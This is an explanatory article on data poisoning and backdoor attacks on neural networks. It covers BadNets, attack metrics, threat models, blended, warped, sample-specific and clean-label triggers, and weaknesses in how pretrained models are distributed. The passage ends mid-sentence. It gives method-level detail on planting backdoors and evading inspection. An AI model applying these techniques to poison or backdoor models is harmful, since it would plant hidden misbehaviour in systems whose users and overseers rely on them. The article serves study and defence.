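# Backdoor attacks on neural networks (BadNets) and data poisoning without a trigger

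## Training, poisoning and how attacks are measured

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The best-known result is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a feature chosen by the attacker. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a road-sign classifier that worked normally except that it classified stop signs with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs.

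Poisoning does not need a trigger. An availability attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one or a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance. A subpopulation attack raises the error on a natural group of inputs, such as photographs of people in one age group, and leaves the error on other inputs unchanged. A backdoor attack makes the model give a wrong answer, usually one fixed target label, whenever the trigger is present.

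Data poisoning is older than the current generation of neural networks. In 2006 Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues showed in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* that a computer worm could keep a detector from learning a usable signature by sending out decoy traffic alongside itself. Two years later Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the spam filter SpamBayes useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages.

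### How a classifier learns

A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. A neural network computes these probabilities in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A layer's outputs are called its activations. The weights and constants together are the network's parameters, θ, and training searches for good values for them.

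The search needs a set D of labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss, a number that is large when the model's prediction is far from the label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss on the example is about 0.1; if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest total:

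$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

For a large network nobody can solve this exactly, so the learner goes downhill in small steps. It draws a random batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest) and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{old} - \eta \nabla_\theta \ell$$

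Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then the learner draws another batch and repeats.

Poisoning works because this sum uses whatever label the dataset gives each example, regardless of who supplied the example or whether the label is true. If the model gives a mislabelled image's label a probability of 1%, that image adds more than forty times as much to the sum as an image whose label the model gives a probability of 90%, and the parameter updates shift accordingly.

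### What a validation set can show

High accuracy on the training examples proves little, since a model could score perfectly by memorising them. Developers therefore hold some labelled examples back and measure accuracy on those. (Many authors distinguish a validation set, for choosing between models, from a test set, for the final measurement. The logic is the same for both.)

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out when such a score is a sound estimate of the model's expected error. The held-out examples must be independent of the model, drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and numerous enough. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calculates that about 10,000 examples put the measured error within one percentage point of the true error with 95% confidence. A more cautious bound, which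 does not rely on the sample being very large, requires about 15,000.

Held-out accuracy is an average over inputs like those in the held-out set, so a poisoning attack can succeed while barely changing it. In a set of 10,000 images, targeted poisoning that flips the answer on one image changes accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. A subpopulation attack that adds 50 points of error on a group making up 1% of the images changes it by half a point, which is still within the margin. A backdoor need not change it at all if no held-out image carries the trigger. Held-out accuracy can be even more misleading if the developer splits the held-out set from data that the attacker has already poisoned. Some held-out images then carry both the trigger and the false label, and the evaluation counts the backdoored output as correct.

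Even without an attacker, one training recipe can yield many models that do about equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. This is called *underspecification*, and a backdoor is a difference of this kind that someone introduces deliberately. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented unintended differences by putting near-optimal models through stress tests. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concluded that accuracy on familiar data cannot, without further assumptions, identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data.

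More testing of the same type may not help either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) formally defines the extreme case, a backdoored model that no efficient algorithm can tell from an honestly trained one using only inputs and outputs. Checking accuracy on a validation set would therefore not reveal the backdoor.

### Feature space and transfer learning

A neural network does most of its computation before the final layer, which only takes weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations and converts them into probabilities. For any input, those activations are the coordinates of a point in feature space, which has one dimension for each neuron in that hidden layer. Training tends to place inputs of the same class near each other in this space, so that the final layer can separate the classes with flat boundaries.

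Two images can be far apart in pixels and look nothing alike to a person, yet be close in feature space because they produce nearly the same activations. The final layer then has to give them nearly the same output. Several attacks exploit this difference, as do several defences, which look for poisoned examples by their position in feature space.

Transfer learning adapts a network trained on one task to a new one. Gu and colleagues explained that the practice was so common because training a large image network from scratch can take weeks on many processors, while adapting an existing one may take a few hours on a single processor. It works because the early layers respond to general features, such as edges and shapes, that are useful for many tasks. Two common methods are last-layer transfer learning, in which the user freezes all but the final layer and trains that layer on the new task,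 and fine-tuning, in which the user starts from the existing parameters and lets all of them change.

Last-layer transfer learning leaves the frozen layers unchanged, so anything a malicious supplier trained into them remains. Fine-tuning can alter it, but isn't guaranteed to. Even if the supplier is honest, an attacker can download a frozen network that is public and compute precisely where any candidate poison will land in the victim's feature space.

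### Poisoning as a change to the objective

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, give the standard formal statement. The attacker adds a set of m examples, $D_p$, to the clean training set D. The learner, who does not know this, minimises

$$\ell(D \cup D_p, f) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \ell(D, f).$$

Altering an existing example fits the same scheme: it amounts to deleting the original from D and putting the altered version in $D_p$.

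The learner runs the ordinary training algorithm, A, and obtains the model $A(D \cup D_p)$. The attacker has a separate objective defined on that model. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) defines the objective of an availability attack as the learner's loss with the sign reversed. For a backdoor, the objective is the loss on inputs that carry the trigger, with the target label in place of the true one. The attacker's optimisation problem therefore contains the learner's. To evaluate a candidate $D_p$ exactly, the attacker would have to train a model on it, and doing this repeatedly takes a lot of computation. Practical attacks either follow a simple rule, such as changing labels or stamping a patch on images, or approximate the effect of training.

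### Three measurements

Researchers describe the outcome of an attack with three numbers. A small experiment in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusager, 2026) gives an example of each. Khan and Abusager used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, with 8,000 pictures for training and 2,000 for testing. Their trigger was a white 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right corner, and they changed the label of every picture with the trigger to class 0.

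The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker supplied or altered. In a training set of 8,000 pictures, a rate of 5% means that the attacker supplied or altered 400.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. A logistic regression model, one of the simplest classifiers, got 1,659 of the 2,000 test pictures right after clean training, or 82.95%. After training with 5% poison, it got 1,646 right, or 82.3%.

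The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Khan and Abusager stamped the square on test pictures from the nine classes other than class 0, the attacker's target, and counted how many the model assigned to class 0. They left out pictures that truly belong to class 0 because a correct answer on those would look like a success. The model assigned 1,740 of the 1,800 stamped pictures to class 0, or 96.67%. A fair evaluation compares this with how often a cleanly trained model assigns the same stamped pictures to class 0, since that model makes mistakes too.

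Khan and Abusager also ran a plain availability attack, in which they gave randomly chosen pictures random wrong labels. The two attacks compare as follows at a poisoning rate of 20%.

| Model | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after label flipping | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate of backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.95% | 77.95% | 82.00% | 98.67% |
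| Linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 70.65% | 73.35% | 99.39% |
| Random forest | 84.55% | 84.35% | 84.45% | 100% |

Label flipping noticeably lowered ordinary accuracy, at least for the two linear models. The backdoor did so only for the support vector machine, which lost 3.3 points. With 2,000 test pictures, chance alone shifts an accuracy near 83% by about 0.8 points either way, so the other two backdoor losses are too small to support much of a conclusion. None of these models is a neural network, so the experiment provides little evidence about how easily networks learn a backdoor. It does show why clean accuracy and attack success rate need to be reported together.

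When targeted poisoning has a single target, one training run gives only a success or a failure, so researchers repeat the attack on many targets and report the share that worked. Nelson and colleagues used 20 target emails when they also tried to block individual legitimate emails. The poisoning rate can be misleading because it counts examples but ignores their size. When the attack emails in the SpamBayes experiment were 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the whole original training set.

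### What the attacker controls

Two attacks with the same success rate may rest on very different assumptions. Three powers account for most of the difference.

An attacker who can choose labels can mount a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned examples carry wrong labels, such as a picture of a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Often somebody else does the labelling. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared platform but antivirus tools label it. The attacker then needs a clean-label attack, whose examples carry labels that a human checker would accept. Such attacks can still work. As early as 2006, Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph*, misled worm detectors with samples that were all correctly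 labelled.

An attacker who controls the training procedure has much more power than one who can only add training examples. In the main scenario of Gu and colleagues, a user sends a network design and training data to an outside company and gets trained parameters back. The user accepts the model if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold. A dishonest company can add examples, change the learning rate or write the parameters by hand, as long as the model keeps the agreed design and passes the accuracy check. Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who can only put new examples where the developer will collect them. This attacker never sees the real training set and has to plan with a separate sample of similar data. Such an attack requires little access when developers gather data from the open web. OpenAI trained its early language model GPT-2 on web pages that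 at least three users of the forum Reddit had interacted with, so a handful of accounts could have placed a page in the training set.

The remaining attacker capability is altering inputs at test time, once the model is in use. Backdoor attacks require this because someone has to add the trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign. Vassilev and colleagues describe them as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training data and test data. Targeted and subpopulation attacks work on unmodified inputs, so the attacker has one less step to carry out and the input contains nothing unusual for a defender to notice.

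### Poisoning and adversarial examples

Backdoor attacks are easy to confuse with adversarial examples because both alter inputs at test time. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small for a person to see, that makes a model misclassify it. The attacker doesn't interfere with training, and instead searches for a change that fools the trained model. Targeted poisoning changes the model and leaves the test input unaltered, while a backdoor attack changes the model during training and the input at test time.

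Researchers have attacked stop sign recognition with both adversarial inputs and backdoors. Evtimov and colleagues computed sticker patterns that made a network that had not been tampered with misread a stop sign, so they were limited to patterns that exploited its existing weaknesses. Gu and colleagues could pick any sticker, including an inconspicuous one, because they had trained the network to respond to it. They called adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models" and expected backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently.

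## The BadNets attack: what is poisoned and what the network learns

Gu and colleagues studied two ways users avoid the cost of training a large network themselves. Some hire a company to train it, and others download a trained network and adapt it. In both cases, a stranger controls most of the training and can supply a backdoored network, which the researchers call a BadNet.

### Two threat models

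In the outsourced case, the user fixes the architecture (the number of layers, their sizes and the nonlinear function between them) and accepts the company's parameters θ' if they pass the accuracy check on a private validation set $D_{valid}$:

$$\text{accuracy}(f_{\theta'}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

The threshold a* may come from the user's knowledge of the task, from a simpler model trained in-house or from a service contract.

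The attacker has to pass this test and also control the answer on triggered inputs. Let P(x) be 1 if the input x carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. Let l(x) be the label that the attacker wants for x, and θ* the parameters that honest training would have produced. Writing f(x) for the class the network picks, the second goal is

$$f_{\theta'}(x) = l(x) \neq f_{\theta^*}(x) \quad \text{whenever } P(x) = 1.$$

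The label l(x) can be one fixed target or depend on the true class. In an untargeted attack, it can be any wrong class.

The attacker's main obstacle is that the architecture is fixed. An attacker who could change it could add a second network that detects the trigger and a layer that overrides the normal output when the trigger is present. The user would notice these extra parts, so the attacker has to make the network the user ordered perform both its normal task and the backdoor task by changing only its weights. It was not obvious in advance that an ordinary network could do both.

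In the download case, the attacker uploads a trained network to a public repository. The user checks it on public data and then retrains some of its layers on private data for a related task. The network has to do well on the original task and, after retraining, on the new one, and still misbehave on triggered inputs. This is harder because the attacker doesn't control the retraining.

### The procedure

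Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors by poisoning the training set:

1. Pick a fraction p of the training images at random.
2. Copy each of these images and stamp the trigger on the copy.
3. Give the copy the label that the attacker wants.
4. Add the copies to the training set, keep the originals, and train.

Because the original images stay in the training set, the poisoning rate is p/(1 + p), so with p = 1 half of the enlarged set is poisoned. Keeping the originals also helps the attack, because the network is trained on the same picture with two different labels, and the trigger is the only difference between the two copies. The network can reach a low loss on both only if its output depends on the trigger.

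In some of the digit experiments, the training error did not converge until the researchers changed the learning rate or the batch size, which only an attacker who runs the training can do.

### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used a small convolutional network and MNIST, a standard set of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from one small patch of the image, and many neurons share the same small table of weights, called a filter, so the layer in effect slides each filter across the image. The network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. When trained on unpoisoned data, it classified 99.5% of digits correctly.

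One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. The researchers first checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, to make sure no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

A single-target attack aims to make the network read triggered images of one digit as another particular digit. The researchers tried all 90 combinations of source and target digit. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean images ranged from 0.45% to 0.67%, against 0.5% for a network trained on clean data. The attack success rate was lowest for turning 1s into 5s, at 99.91%.

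The all-to-all attack labelled triggered images of each digit i as i + 1. This is more demanding than switching to one fixed label, because the network must still recognise the digit when it detects the trigger. The average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the honest network. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the difference is two or three images, too few to show that the backdoor helped. On triggered images the error, measured against the attacker's labels, was 0.56%. That is close to the honest network's error on clean images, so failures to detect the trigger cannot have added many errors.

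The BadNets paper also compared poisoning rates of 10%, 33% and 50%. Higher rates lowered the error on triggered images and raised it on clean ones, but the attack already worked at 10%. That would be a lot of a training set for an outsider to supply, but the company that runs the training can add it with almost no effort.

### Traffic signs

A road-sign system has to find a sign before classifying it. Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a detector that combines a convolutional network that extracts features, a network that proposes regions where an object might be, and a classifier for those regions. They trained it on 8,612 images of US roads in which every sign had a bounding box and was labeled as stop, speed limit or warning.

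The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign. The researchers added them digitally and used the bounding boxes to place and scale them. They could not tilt a sticker to match its sign because the dataset did not record angles. In the main attack, stop signs with a sticker got the label "speed limit". The results, in per cent, were:

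| Test images | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs, correct | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs, correct | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs, correct | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| All clean signs, correct | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stop signs with sticker, read as speed limit | not given | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

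The paper did not report how often the honest network misread stickered stop signs as speed limits. The notes to the code that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg released include this rate, from a rerun on a slightly different split of the data. In the rerun, the honest network misread fewer than 1.5% of the stickered stop signs this way, while the backdoored networks misread 90.9% to 92.1%, so almost all of the effect comes from the backdoor.

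BadNets states in its introduction that clean accuracy fell by less than 1%. This holds for the yellow square, which lowered it by 0.7 points, and for the flower, which did not lower it, but the bomb lowered it by 2.9 points. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell further, by 12.0 points with the bomb, 5.4 with the yellow square and 3.6 with the flower. The overall figures are consistent with a test set in which only about 22% of signs were speed limits, so that even a 12-point loss in that class would lower overall accuracy by less than three points.

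In the original experiment, a user who checked the accuracy on each class separately would have noticed something wrong with the bomb network. The same check would have found nothing in the rerun, where the bomb network classified 84.1% of speed-limit signs correctly and the clean network 83.3%. The original loss of accuracy may have come from that particular training run or data split, and a backdoor can evidently be planted without it.

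A second attack gave each triggered sign a random wrong label. With a yellow square sticker as the trigger, the backdoored network correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the sticker. The honestly trained network correctly classified 82.0% of them and 90.0% of clean signs, so the sticker alone lowers accuracy by 8 points and the backdoor lowers it by roughly 81 more. The backdoor also reduced accuracy on clean signs by 3.6 points, to 86.4%.

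The researchers also tested the yellow-square trigger on a real sign by photographing a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a backdoor trained on digitally altered images can work on a physical object, but one photograph isn't enough to estimate the success rate at other distances and angles or in other lighting.

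### What the network learned

The researchers plotted the first-layer filters of the all-to-all digit networks and found some that appeared dedicated to the trigger. They found none in the traffic-sign networks. They suggested that because signs, and therefore stickers, appear at many sizes and angles, the network may build up its trigger detector over several layers, as it does for other complex shapes.

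The trigger detector showed up later in the network, in the last convolutional layer. The BadNets paper averaged that layer's activations over clean images and over images with the sticker, using the network from the random-label attack. Three groups of neurons were active when the sticker was present and appeared to be inactive otherwise. The other neurons' activations hardly differed between the two sets of images.

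Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derived a similar result in a model small enough to solve exactly. It is a single neuron,

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c,$$

whose sign decides between two classes. The terms w·x + c form an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term responds to inputs that lie far out along the direction u, and β sets its strength. The clean data are two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in the trigger direction and gives them the other class's label.

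Training sets β to zero on clean data, but poison makes β negative, so the model assigns points far out along the trigger direction to the attacker's class. The poisoned model therefore has a trigger detector that the clean model lacks. The poison also shifts the outputs for the two clean classes, but one class gains about as much accuracy as the other loses, so overall clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π².

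The detector also lets the attack succeed with less poison. In a purely linear model the trigger's effect grows with πα², and with the detector it grows with πα⁴. For the same effect with a hundredth of the poison, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong with the detector. In a test with statistics taken from MNIST images of 3s and 8s, poisoning 1% of one class gave a success rate of 97% with the detector and 15% without it, at the same trigger strength.

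Seddik and Seddik simplify the derivation by setting u to the direction that best detects the trigger, rather than learning u through training. When they trained u by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. The result makes the dedicated neurons of the traffic-sign network easier to understand, though one neuron is much simpler than a deep network.

A dedicated detector may respond to more than the exact sticker used in training. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that backdoored image networks map many different pixel patterns to the same region of feature space, and that patterns the attacker never used in training can also set off the backdoor.

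The trigger detector finds little or nothing to respond to in clean images, so the user's acceptance test misses it. In the digit experiment, the trigger's corner was dark in every clean image, so adding more clean images to the validation set would not have helped. Gu and colleagues suggested finding and inspecting the parts of a network that never become active during validation, and later pruning defences used this idea.

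### Retraining on Swedish signs

To test the download scenario, the researchers retrained a backdoored US network on clean images of Swedish traffic signs, which come in five classes. They froze the convolutional layers and trained the three fully connected layers from scratch, a common method at the time. For comparison, they did the same with a US network without a backdoor.

The honest Swedish network classified 72.7% of clean signs and 70.2% of triggered signs correctly. The backdoored network classified 74.9% and 61.6% correctly. The trigger therefore lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points, and the honest network's 2.5-point drop suggests that 2.5 of those points would have been lost without the backdoor. On triggered signs alone, the two networks differed by 8.6 points. The sticker's own effect was much larger in some classes. On warning signs, accuracy fell by 17.3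 points for the honest network and 22.6 for the backdoored one.

These losses are far smaller than the 25% that Gu and colleagues report in their abstract. That figure matches a strengthened version of the attack. Before releasing the US network, the attacker finds the three groups of trigger neurons and multiplies their input weights by a factor k so that they respond more strongly. The last column of the table below shows how far accuracy on triggered signs falls below the honest network's 70.2%.

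| Amplification k | Clean signs correct (%) | Triggered signs correct (%) | Cost of the trigger (points) | Shortfall on triggered signs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain backdoor) | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 | 20.5 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 | 25.1 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 | 29.7 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 | 35.9 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 | 37.4 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 | 39.4 |

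The shortfall at k = 20 is 25.1 points. Clean accuracy is 4.4 points lower than the honest network's and 6.6 points lower than the plain backdoor's, both larger drops than the 3% the researchers mention. Beyond k = 50 the attacker gains almost nothing, because accuracy on clean and triggered signs falls at about the same rate.

The amplification experiment is also the best evidence that these neurons matter, because it changes them and measures the effect. But it counts against the claim that they are active only when the trigger is present. If they were completely inactive on clean images, multiplying their input weights should have barely changed clean accuracy, but it fell by 15.5 points between k = 1 and k = 100.

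The Swedish attack lowers accuracy but does not produce a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. This is probably because retraining replaced the layers that connected the trigger neurons to particular labels. Clean Swedish images barely activate those neurons, so training does little to adjust the new weights leading out of them. When a sticker activates the neurons, those weights alter the output in a way the attacker did not control.

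*Latent backdoors*, introduced in *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), give the attacker that choice. The attacker guesses a class that the user's future task will include, trains a backdoor for that class into the network, and then removes the class from the output layer. The backdoor becomes active when the user retrains the network on a task that includes the class. This attack also depends on frozen layers. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) note in *Poison-then-Hide* that its success rate drops from 99% to 0% if the user retrains every layer, whereas the success rate of their own attack reaches up to 97% under the same retraining.

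### How pretrained models reached their users

An attacker who wants to exploit transfer learning has to get a backdoored model to the user. To see how hard that would be, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pretrained networks, with 39 models. A public wiki linked to each model's page, which was supposed to give a download address and a SHA-1 hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it.

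An attacker could edit the wiki to add a model or redirect a link, break into the server that held the file, or replace the file in transit if the connection was unencrypted. An attacker who edited the wiki could also list a hash that matched the backdoored file. In the other two cases, users could detect the attack by checking the downloaded file against the listed hash.

Many users seem not to have checked the hashes. The hash listed for Network in Network, a popular model, did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The researchers suspected that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. Another 22 pages listed no hash. Scripts could convert Caffe models for use in TensorFlow, Apple's CoreML and several other frameworks, so a backdoored model could have spread beyond Caffe's users.

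In the extended version they published in 2019, Gu and colleagues found little improvement. Of 27 model pages, 20 had no hash. Caffe's download script checked hashes but failed to run on 22 of the 27 models. In Keras, another popular framework, a bug disabled the check, so Keras downloaded and loaded a model even after the researchers replaced its hash with zeros. They reported the bug.

The BadNets paper recommended that users get models from trusted sources over channels that protect the file in transit, and that repositories require digital signatures, as software distributors often do. A signature ties the file to a particular publisher, whereas a hash on a page that anyone can edit shows only that the file matches the posted hash.

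Model signing arrived some years later. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a general tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's model hub Kaggle has adopted the same standard, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025).

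A developer's signature on a language model covers the original weights, but many users run compressed copies, usually made by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies and found that none recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and confirm the result.

Users' habits have not changed much either. Hugging Face, today's dominant repository, hosts more than two million models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) tracked 16,977 of them that a security scanner had flagged and found 3,757 still referenced in public code. None of the recurring code patterns extracted in the study verified where a model came from. The scanner's warnings concern malicious code and altered architectures, but a BadNet has neither, because its backdoor lies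 in the weights of an ordinary architecture. A signature would not help a user who had outsourced the training to a dishonest company, because the company would sign the backdoored model itself.

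## Image backdoors with hidden triggers or correct labels

Anyone who looked through the BadNets training images could spot the poisoned ones by their visible patches or their incorrect labels. This is a problem for an attacker who can only add images to someone else's dataset, but it matters little to a dishonest company that runs the training itself.

Even a simple check can expose wrong labels. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, ran it on a training set of 50,000 that included 100 images poisoned in the BadNets style, and inspected the images with the highest loss. The top 300 included about 20 poisoned images, whereas a random 300 would include fewer than one on average.

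### Fainter triggers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a pattern into the whole picture instead of pasting a patch onto it. For an image x and a pattern k, the poisoned image is

$$x' = \alpha k + (1 - \alpha) x.$$

The blend ratio α sets the strength of the pattern. At α = 0.2, an image pixel with brightness 100 blended with a pattern pixel with brightness 200 becomes 120. The attacker can use a low ratio for the training images, which somebody may inspect, and a higher one at test time.

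Chen and colleagues attacked a face recognition network trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The attacker knew neither the network's design nor its training images. The researchers blended random noise into 115 other faces at a ratio of 0.2 and labelled them all as the target person, which poisoned about 0.02% of the training data. The network's accuracy on clean images was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning. The attack worked reliably only when the noise in the test images was much stronger than in the training data. It succeeded 97.4% of the time at a ratio of 0.5, but 53.7% at 0.2 and 1.8% at 0.1.

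Warping slightly changes the shape of a picture without adding anything to it. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) drew a random displacement for each point of a 4×4 grid over the image, then interpolated to get a smooth displacement for every pixel. They used this warping field as the trigger and applied the same one to every poisoned image. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes with 50,000 training images. With 10% of the images warped and relabelled, the attack success rate was 99.55% and clean accuracy was 94.15%.

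Networks trained on the warped images alone reached similar figures, but they had learned to detect small pixel artefacts instead of the warp. Nguyen and Tran fixed this by warping another 20% of the images with randomly altered versions of the field and keeping their correct labels. The network then had to distinguish the attacker's warp from similar ones, and it classified 93.55% of randomly warped test images correctly. Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker controls the training.

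To test whether people could see the warp, the researchers explained the attack to 40 participants and showed them 25 genuine and 25 warped traffic signs. Participants mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine ones, compared with 8.7% of signs with a patch. Guessing would have given 50%, so people who knew what to look for could detect the warp somewhat better than chance, though the paper's title calls it "imperceptible".

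A trigger can also differ from image to image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained one network to hide a short string in a picture as faint noise, and another to read the string back. The noise is the trigger, and it depends on the picture. On 100,000 training images from 200 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, poisoning 10% of the images gave a success rate of 99.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.8% to 85.5%. When the researchers added the noise made for one picture to another, the success rate dropped to 23.3%. On a dataset of faces it stayed at 98.1%, so those triggers were nearly interchangeable, perhaps because faces are so alike.

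Li and colleagues also found that, on standard measures of distortion, images with a blended trigger scored closer to the originals than their own poisoned images did, even though the blended trigger was quite obvious on dark backgrounds. A low distortion score is therefore weak evidence that a person would miss the trigger.

### What a trigger must keep constant

A backdoor can fail if the trigger at test time differs from the one in training. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, stamped a 3×3-pixel square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images at a poisoning rate of 25%. The attack success rate was 100% with the square in its original place and below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels. Darkening the square's grey pixels also lowered the success rate sharply, but brightening them did not. Chen and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with blended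 patterns, which worked better when stronger than in training and worse when weaker.

The sensitivity to position depends partly on how the researchers prepared the data. They cropped the images at random before stamping them, so the square was always in the same place during training. In a second version, they randomly flipped, shrank and padded the stamped images during training. This attack had a 100% success rate even when they flipped the test images or shrank them by four pixels. Either change had reduced the original attack's success rate to below 2%. The second version also worked on a few photographs of printed pictures, where the original failed. Similar variation may explain why a real Post-it note set off the BadNets stop-sign backdoor, since the stickers in that training set varied in size and position along with the signs.

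The property that the network learned to detect must stay constant, and the attacker can influence which property that is by varying the poisoned examples. If a sticker's position varies in training, it can also vary at test time, but the sticker must look the same. In WaNet, the warping field must stay the same. With sample-specific triggers, the noise changes from image to image, but the encoder and the hidden string stay the same.

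### Backdoors with correct labels

All the attacks described so far use wrong labels. The obvious way to avoid wrong labels is to stamp the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. If the target is "bird", the attacker stamps pictures of birds and leaves their labels unchanged.

Stamping a trigger on correctly labelled images barely works. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) compared wrong and correct labels on CIFAR-10 with 25 stamped images, a poisoning rate of 0.05%. The success rate was 88.12% with wrong labels and 2.60% with correct ones. Stamping more images helps only a little. When Turner and colleagues stamped 1,250 of the 5,000 images in the target class, only one of the ten classes they tried as targets gave a success rate above 50%.

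A network that has learned what birds look like may give a stamped bird's label a probability of 99%, which makes the loss about 0.01. The gradient is then close to zero, so training does little to connect the stamp with the label. A stamped truck labelled "bird", however, has a high loss until the network learns to use the stamp, because nothing else in the picture suggests a bird.

Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise. In their more effective method, the attacker takes a separately trained classifier f and searches for a small change to the image x that makes its correct label y look as unlikely as possible:

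$$x_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\| \leq \varepsilon} \ell(f(x'), y)$$

The attacker then stamps the trigger on $x_{adv}$ and keeps the label y. $x_{adv}$ is calculated in the same way as an adversarial example, but here it goes into the training set. The limit ε keeps the change small enough that a person still sees a bird, though the researchers confirmed this only by their own inspection.

With 75 such images, which made up 1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the training set, the success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. The researchers also tracked the loss on poisoned images during training. It was as low as the loss on clean images, or lower, when the trigger was present, but it stayed high when they removed the trigger. The network therefore relied heavily on the trigger to classify these images.

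Making the images harder to classify doesn't always strengthen the attack, however. When Turner and colleagues added random noise to the images before stamping them with the trigger, a little noise made the attack stronger, but a lot made it weaker. They suggested that if an image has no clear content left, the network can learn to use the trigger only when there are no other useful features. At test time, the trigger has to override a clear picture of, say, a truck. Adversarial changes prepare the network for this because they add features of a wrong class, which the trigger must outweigh during training.

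Developers often crop and flip training images at random, which made a trigger in one corner almost useless, so the researchers placed it in all four corners. They also made it fainter in the training images. The attack still worked with at least 300 poisoned images per class, especially when they used the trigger at full strength on test images.

### Poison that does not contain the trigger

The attacker can also keep the trigger out of the training set altogether. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash made poisoned images that look like the target class but lie close to triggered images in feature space. Let t be a picture from the target class, such as a dog, and let $\tilde{s}$ be a picture from another class with the trigger pasted on. Writing f for the network's internal features, the attacker solves

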